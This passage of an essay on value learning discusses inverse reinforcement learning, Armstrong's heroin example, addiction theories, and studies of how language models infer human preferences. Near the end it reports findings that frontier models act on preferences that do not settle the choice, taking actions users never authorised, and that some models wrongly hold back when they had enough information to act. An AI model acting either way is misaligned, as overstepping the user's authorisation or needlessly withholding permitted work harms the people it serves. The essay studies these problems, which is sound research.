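A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the absurd pairs were easy to exclude. That morning, the commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, though they could have stabbed themselves instead. Anyone who accepts that the commenter preferred the sandwich can discard the zero reward and the sign-flipped rewards. The commenter argued that a large set of such examples should exclude most of the dangerous reward functions.

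Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but a great many reward functions are simpler than the sensible one. Ruling them all out takes so much information that the designer ends up specifying the sensible reward function by hand. The commenter doubted this, because each test removes a whole class of reward functions and the rest might be learnable from data. Armstrong said he would need to see the constraints written out. He also said he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work and had a research programme for defining the missing assumptions.

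The commenter then sketched a scoring rule under which a good pair predicts the person's behaviour and has a reward function that gives high scores to what the person actually does. If the drug overrides the person's values, this rule favours the wrong reward function in the heroin example, though it seems reasonable for sandwiches. In the 2017 model, the choices people make with and without the injection score a total of 1.5 under the twisted reward and only 0.5 under the enjoyment reward.

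Another of the commenter's readers questioned a different constraint, that people must do better than chance at getting what they want. If human actions are making a dystopia more likely, an AI using this constraint might infer that people want one.

The knife test rules out pairs that nobody believes. Both readings of the heroin example pass it, because some real people have conditional preferences and drugs have overridden the preferences of others.

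### What an observer can learn when the planner is known

Later researchers have mostly set the general problem aside and studied what an observer can infer from behaviour after assuming a particular planner. Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two difficulties with this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Several reward functions may fit the behaviour even when the assumed planner is right, and in practice the assumed planner will be at least slightly wrong.

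Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists face the first difficulty too. Suppose an economist watches somebody choose between two actions in each of two situations. This gives two probabilities, but the economist's model has eleven unknowns, covering the person's rewards, their beliefs about where each action leads, and how much they discount the future. Even if the person is noisily rational, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that they choose it always fits their choices perfectly. This solution is similar to the greedy pair, and it can give wrong predictions once the environment changes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant, but the proof assumes the planner is known.

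For some planners, even complete knowledge of the planner is not enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits of exercise have a reward of 30. The person divides a reward one step away by two and a reward two steps away by three. Before joining, they value the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. Once they are members, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of people who discount this way is not enough to identify the best policy for them. It is also unclear what "best" means here, since the person's preferences before and after joining conflict.

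An observer who makes stronger assumptions about a person can learn more about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero over time, the observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, but no method can reliably recover how much the person values each option. If the observer instead assumes that the person is noisily rational and that their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the observer can also recover those values, up to a constant.

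Mistaken perception causes a similar problem. A gambler who fails to notice half their wins on a machine that pays out 90% of the time will play exactly like a gambler who notices every win on a machine that pays out 45% of the time. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that an observer who sees only the gamblers' choices cannot do better than chance at telling them apart, however long they play. The observer can detect some other biases by intervening. If the observer makes a machine lose repeatedly, an unbiased gambler will give up on it, while one who explains away losses will keep playing. This test cannot detect the gambler who overlooks wins, because a machine that keeps losing produces no wins to overlook.

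Interventions like this do not contradict Theorem 1. Biechy and colleagues ask which of two specified kinds of gambler they are watching, and the two respond differently to the losses, whereas the heroin readings agree on how the human responds to everything the AI might do. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that when two possibilities give identical records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on the records is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The procedure must choose each action with the same probability in both cases, so its probabilities of being right in the two cases add up to at most one. An AI deciding whether to inject the human is in this position.

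### How far a slightly wrong planner misleads

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when the available actions form a continuous range, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. However, their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer sees, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also prove that the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, provided that raising the reward for an option never makes a person who already prefers it switch away, and that some related conditions hold. In their experiments, including one with human players of a moon-landing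 game, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that those conditions hold in general. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, since two functions can be numerically close but rank all policies in opposite order. They instead use a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in reverse.

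On this scale, the error in the inferred reward can reach 0.5 if the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about how the environment responds to actions. This holds for all the standard planners. But the observer can be completely wrong about how noisy a noisily rational person is and still rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate's results concern what an observer can guarantee, so they are compatible with the good results that Hong and colleagues found in practice. They are more worrying for an AI that acts on its conclusions in situations nobody has tested.

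Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that large errors can also arise without a contrived example. In these simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed inferences about what the person wanted far more than the irrationality itself did. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to them.

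The observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a flashy package because they had no way to judge the cheaper one, and a robot that concludes the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the person's true reward function. Similarly, the drug may have made it impossible for the injected human to choose the feast. An AI that thinks they could have chosen it would then count every dose as evidence that they prefer heroin.

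## What could tell a value from a bias

### The poker hand

If behaviour and simplicity can't show which planner is right, something else has to. Many people first suggest watching the person in other parts of their life. Armstrong's example of Alice, a poker player, shows how much an observer can learn that way.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's version of the hand, Alice holds the king of clubs and the king of hearts. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. That gives her a full house, and Bob beats her only if he holds the other two tens. If Bob's cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and either choice ends the hand.

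She calls, perhaps because she wants money and has judged from the cards that she will win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, thinks winning a big pot would flatter him, and has judged from his confidence that he has the tens. She would have folded if she wanted money but trusted Bob's confidence, or if she wanted Bob but trusted the odds. The call rules out those two combinations of motive and belief, but it doesn't rule out either motive.

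An observer who already knew the motive could work out the belief. Rawat and Rust mention a study of tennis in which the server gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, which makes it easier to infer what the server believes. If Alice wants only money, her call shows that she expects to win.

An observer could look for Alice's motive elsewhere, such as in how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. Armstrong accepts that this would usually work on a human Alice, although he points out that people have strong reasons to lie about both sexual interest and poker strategy. In the "non-human Alice" instalment of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he argues that the observer is relying on many assumptions about how humans are built. An agent could want Bob and yet act like a money-seeker in every situation. She would ignore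 his flirting, tell her friends that she plays for the money, and fold if she saw two tens in his hand. Nobody has met a human like this, but behaviour alone does not rule out such an agent.

Suppose the uninjected human asks a friend to keep heroin away from them later, even if they beg for it. Most people would conclude that the drug overrides the human's values. The request is evidence against the simple twisted reward, because a rational person with that reward would want their injected self to have the drug. But it fits a more elaborate reward function that rewards making such requests beforehand and getting heroin afterwards. An observer who dismisses that reward function is using knowledge of what humans tend to want, which did not come from this human's behaviour.

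### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix on Alice gives two short programs that she might be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but it seems clear that Alice is trying to win money if she is running the first and trying to lose to Bob if she is running the second.

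This evidence is outside the scope of the theorem that any reward function fits any policy, because the theorem concerns an observer who sees only the policy. Two programs can give the same output for every input but calculate it differently, and someone who reads the code can see the difference. The two programs in the appendix are not quite such a pair, because if Bob played timidly, the second would fold and the first would still call.

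A pair that does agree in every hand is easy to write. A modified version of the first program could store one minus the card estimate under the name "chance of winning", and call if the stored number is below one half. It would call exactly when the first program does. Going by the name, the new program is trying to lose and has its odds backwards. But the name could be wrong and the stored number could be the chance of losing, in which case the program is trying to win.

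Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, the question of what makes a symbol inside a system mean one thing and not another. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their reading of the two programs depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest, but a brain has no variable names.

Armstrong thinks the rest of an agent's internal machinery can often settle what one component means. If a component learns from experience, and its output for a given style of play rises after Bob turns out to have held strong cards, it is probably estimating the strength of Bob's hand. A harder case comes from the word game Codenames. Bob says "aquatic" to hint at "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York", which is on the coast. Suppose her map of Bob's word associations gets worse with every round. She could be trying to win but modelling her teammate very badly, or she could be trying to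 lose, using the map to track what Bob doesn't mean. Armstrong favours the first description if the map belongs to a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him.

The following example uses the scores from the 2017 model to illustrate what a matching pair of mechanisms for the injected human might look like. Real brains are surely messier.

- In one mechanism, the injection changes the values that the human's brain assigns, so that heroin gets 1 and the feast gets 1/3. The human then picks whichever has the higher value.
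- In the other, the brain still assigns 0 to heroin and 1/2 to the feast, but the injection switches on a separate circuit that produces heroin-seeking whatever those values are.

Both humans choose heroin. If a scientist raised the value of the feast to 2, the first human would switch to the feast and the second would keep seeking heroin. Armstrong suggested this test for an override in 2017, and knowing the mechanism lets a scientist run the test.

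The second mechanism is good evidence of an override, but the first is much weaker evidence that the human wants heroin, because the injection may have changed the human's values. A scan would show the same thing whether we called the result a conditional preference or an injury. Somebody still has to decide whether to count the values from before the injection or those from after it.

### Regret, sincere statements and shared judgements

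That decision is a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann say it is easiest to write one down as a change to the AI's prior probabilities for the compatible pairs. In their example, a spelling bee contestant gets a letter of "normative" wrong, swears, calls themselves an idiot, goes red and looks at the floor. The theorem implies that none of this shows the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. But an AI could assume that embarrassment is evidence about a person's reward function and not just a physical reaction.

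They add that nobody should want an AI that minimises embarrassment, since it could do so by cancelling all spelling bees, and that nobody should have to label every blush by hand. We can't use Occam's razor to choose a normative assumption, but we can use it to extend one to new cases, because it is simpler to suppose that most instances of shame mean roughly the same thing than that each means something different.

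*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* sorts the evidence by how it reveals the models people use to judge situations. Somebody could inspect those models directly, as with the poker programs. Regret and surprise show that an outcome differed from what the person's model predicted. (Regret here means the emotion, not the measure of lost value used elsewhere.) An AI could also treat certain statements as sincere. Armstrong would trust a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer more than a worker with an insecure job speaking on stage to the whole office.

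Regret is mixed evidence in the heroin case, because a person may regret last night's dose in the morning and by the evening regret having thrown the rest away. Sincerity is not decisive either, since the person can sincerely say "I don't want heroin" before the injection and "I want more" after it. To give more weight to the first statement, an AI must also assume that people judge their own interests better when they are not on the drug. Nearly everybody would accept that assumption, but the AI still needs a source for it.

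People also change their minds while sober. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps revising their opinion about whether it satisfies their deeper preferences. The revisions come from introspection, argument or brain scans, while the experience of taking heroin stays the same. The reader suggested using the verdict the philosopher would reach after long thought, but worried that the philosopher might never settle on one. Armstrong replied that whether a drive is a value or a bias is indeterminate in principle, but that people can make some good judgements in practice.

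Armstrong called the whole problem of inferring what people want "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People do it constantly, and mostly agree with one another and with the person concerned. Armstrong attributes this agreement to evolution, which has given everyone similar ways of understanding other people. An AI designer would therefore only have to extract the assumptions people already use, rather than derive the right ones from first principles. Most people think that someone secretly injected with heroin is not in a good position to say what they want, so those assumptions give a fairly clear answer in the heroin example.

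Armstrong acknowledges that this agreement has limits. He expects people's judgements to work well only in fairly typical situations, and an AI that can reshape human brains would create very untypical ones. Designers may also rely on these judgements without noticing. For example, a programmer who trains a clickbait detector is making a judgement about values and biases when deciding which articles people click on but don't really want to read.

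### Are the assumptions any easier to find?

A commenter under the non-human Alice post thought that this moved the problem without making it easier. If nobody can identify a person's preferences from their behaviour, nobody can identify how that person infers other people's preferences either. The commenter also worried that an AI that copies my current method of judging what you want would copy mistakes that I would correct on reflection.

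Armstrong replied that the method is more valuable than any single answer, because an AI that has learned it can apply it to everybody. He also argued that the method is part of what "human values" means. In his view, there are no human values in the world for us to discover, but how humans model one another's values is a fact we could investigate.

When the commenter pressed him, Armstrong conceded that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, but he didn't think either problem was insoluble. He proposed that people build small models of real or imagined situations and label parts of them as better or worse. He called a model together with its labels a "proto-preference". He said the theorem doesn't apply because finding a proto-preference means looking inside the brain. Finding one also requires the normative assumption that these labels, once somebody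 has combined them sensibly, amount to what the person wants.

The commenter found this usefully specific and called it the approach to value learning they were most optimistic about. But they objected that when one person imagines another's point of view, the first person's brain contains both people's labels, and somebody has to tell them apart. They also predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not find such labels now and would not be able to in ten years. Armstrong granted that his appeal to neuroscience was close to science fiction for now, but hoped the definition would at least help designers see when cruder methods, such as asking people, were likely to fail.

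I think the commenter is right that there is no shortcut, but the regress does stop at an assumption that people are willing to accept. The heroin example is useful partly because it shows how quickly they accept one.

### Theories of addiction

Scholars of real addiction have defended both readings of the heroin example. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, supports the rational one. In its model, a person's past consumption builds up a stock that affects how they feel today. With a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the person worse off overall but makes the next dose more valuable to them. The person foresees this and plans accordingly. So they may sensibly avoid the drug before any exposure and sensibly seek it afterwards, as in Armstrong's example.

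Their normative assumption is that an addict's choices show what is best for the addict, given the stock. An AI that adopted the model still would not inject anybody with a harmful drug, because the forced dose would raise the value of the next one but lower the person's overall wellbeing. A commenter on the 2016 post had made the same argument by subtracting a constant from the injected half of the preference. But the AI might keep supplying someone who was already addicted.

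Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel took the opposite view to Becker and Murphy in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). In their model, addicts usually decide in a "cold" mode, weighing the consequences. Cues associated with past use, such as a place or a smell, can trigger a "hot" mode in which addicts take the drug whatever their preferences are. This model is very close to the override planner. Its addicts know that cues can do this and try to avoid them, so evidence that addicts plan ahead doesn't by itself favour Becker and Murphy.

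Bernheim and Rangel assume that cold choices reveal what a person wants and that hot ones can be mistakes. They support this with evidence from neuroscience, arguing that addictive drugs disrupt how the brain forecasts pleasure, so that the addict's craving exceeds any enjoyment that follows. This empirical finding does not itself establish that enjoyment, rather than craving, is the measure of what is good for the addict.

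The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes two kinds of addict. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the second desire. The willing addict is content with the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Both take the drug. Frankfurt was writing about free will, so an AI that used his distinction would need the added assumption that it should serve the desires a person wants to act on. Armstrong similarly does not count reflexes as values, but does count people's attitudes towards their own reflexes. Checking how people regard their own desires works well for an addict who hates the craving, but less well if the injection also makes the human glad to crave heroin.

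### What language models have learned

Armstrong expected that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, would be hard to give an AI. People use it without being able to explain how, so he thought designers would have to build it in deliberately. A reader replied that the same argument would apply to recognising cats in pictures, which general-purpose methods learned to do from examples. Armstrong agreed that such methods might work here too with the right data, but he didn't think they would remove the underlying ambiguity.

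In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed language models which set of objects a person had picked from several and asked what the person liked. Over 47 such observations, GPT-4o's inferences, when it reasoned step by step, correlated at 0.97 with people's. By this measure, the model had learned the shared judgements that Armstrong wanted to extract, at least for ordinary choices.

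GPT-4o also shared the human habit of assuming that other people are more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict human choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choices that maximised expected winnings, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked it about monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and came closer to what the humans had done. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports a similar result for somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a number-guessing game. An AI with this habit would tend to infer the twisted reward, unless it also learned that people stop presuming rationality when somebody is drugged.

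A model that matches people's answers on one task may still lack a general grasp of what people want. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested the model in two fictional settings, giving it a character's action and some of the character's mental states and asking it to infer the missing one. Its inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about the other mental states did not carry over reliably.

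Models can also infer preferences where there is no evidence of any. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and the open model Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one condition, people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits, since anyone who thought the currencies equal would make it. The models then chose between a safe sum in one currency and a lottery that paid out in either. Over 400 sessions, they favoured the currency that people had picked. In other experiments, the models read scientific papers that described loss aversion as a bias. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models showed in their own choices. They were choosing for themselves and not for a user, but the result suggests that calling a behaviour a bias doesn't stop a model from copying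 it.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) showed a more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, demonstrations of household-style tasks. The model correctly identified about 63% of preferences between options and 52% of preferences about sequences.

An AI in the heroin example also needs to notice when the evidence doesn't settle what to do. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences determine an action, and warns that an AI agent may then do things the user never authorised. The later *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) found that OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude erred mostly in the other direction. Of Astra's 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 came on tasks where the model had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude's 551. Holding back too often is the safer mistake for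 an AI that could inject someone with heroin, although it would be a nuisance in one that books flights.

Some systems ask a language model to put numbers on a person's preferences and then act on them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such numbers are consistent with each other. For example, if a model estimates that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would make up for swapping them. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. An AI that compared heroin with a feast in this way might decide differently depending on how it asked the question.

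*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes an experiment close to Armstrong's subject, in which small language models played a heroin user choosing between money now and more money later. A model with four billion parameters nearly always took the money now, giving the need to pay for treatment and daily living as its reason. One with eight billion chose to wait, and the reasons it gave were about recovery and building better habits. Real heroin users tend to be more impulsive than other people, so the larger model predicted their behaviour badly. But many people in recovery would describe what they want in much the same terms as the larger model, and an AI that had learned only to predict their choices would miss what they want.

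Developers already make normative assumptions of this kind when they train chatbots on human feedback. The usual method treats people's choices between answers as noisily rational, with one fixed number for how rational everybody is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead has a language model judge how likely each choice is to be biased, and adjusts the number for that choice. This improved the learned reward even when the judge was imperfect. In the heroin example, a judge that marked the injected human's choices as unreliable would leave the AI to learn mainly from the uninjected human's choices. The paper raises the question of what a "true" preference could be if it is not the one a person expresses. It responds that the method reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational, but somebody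 also had to decide what counted as a mistake in those experiments.
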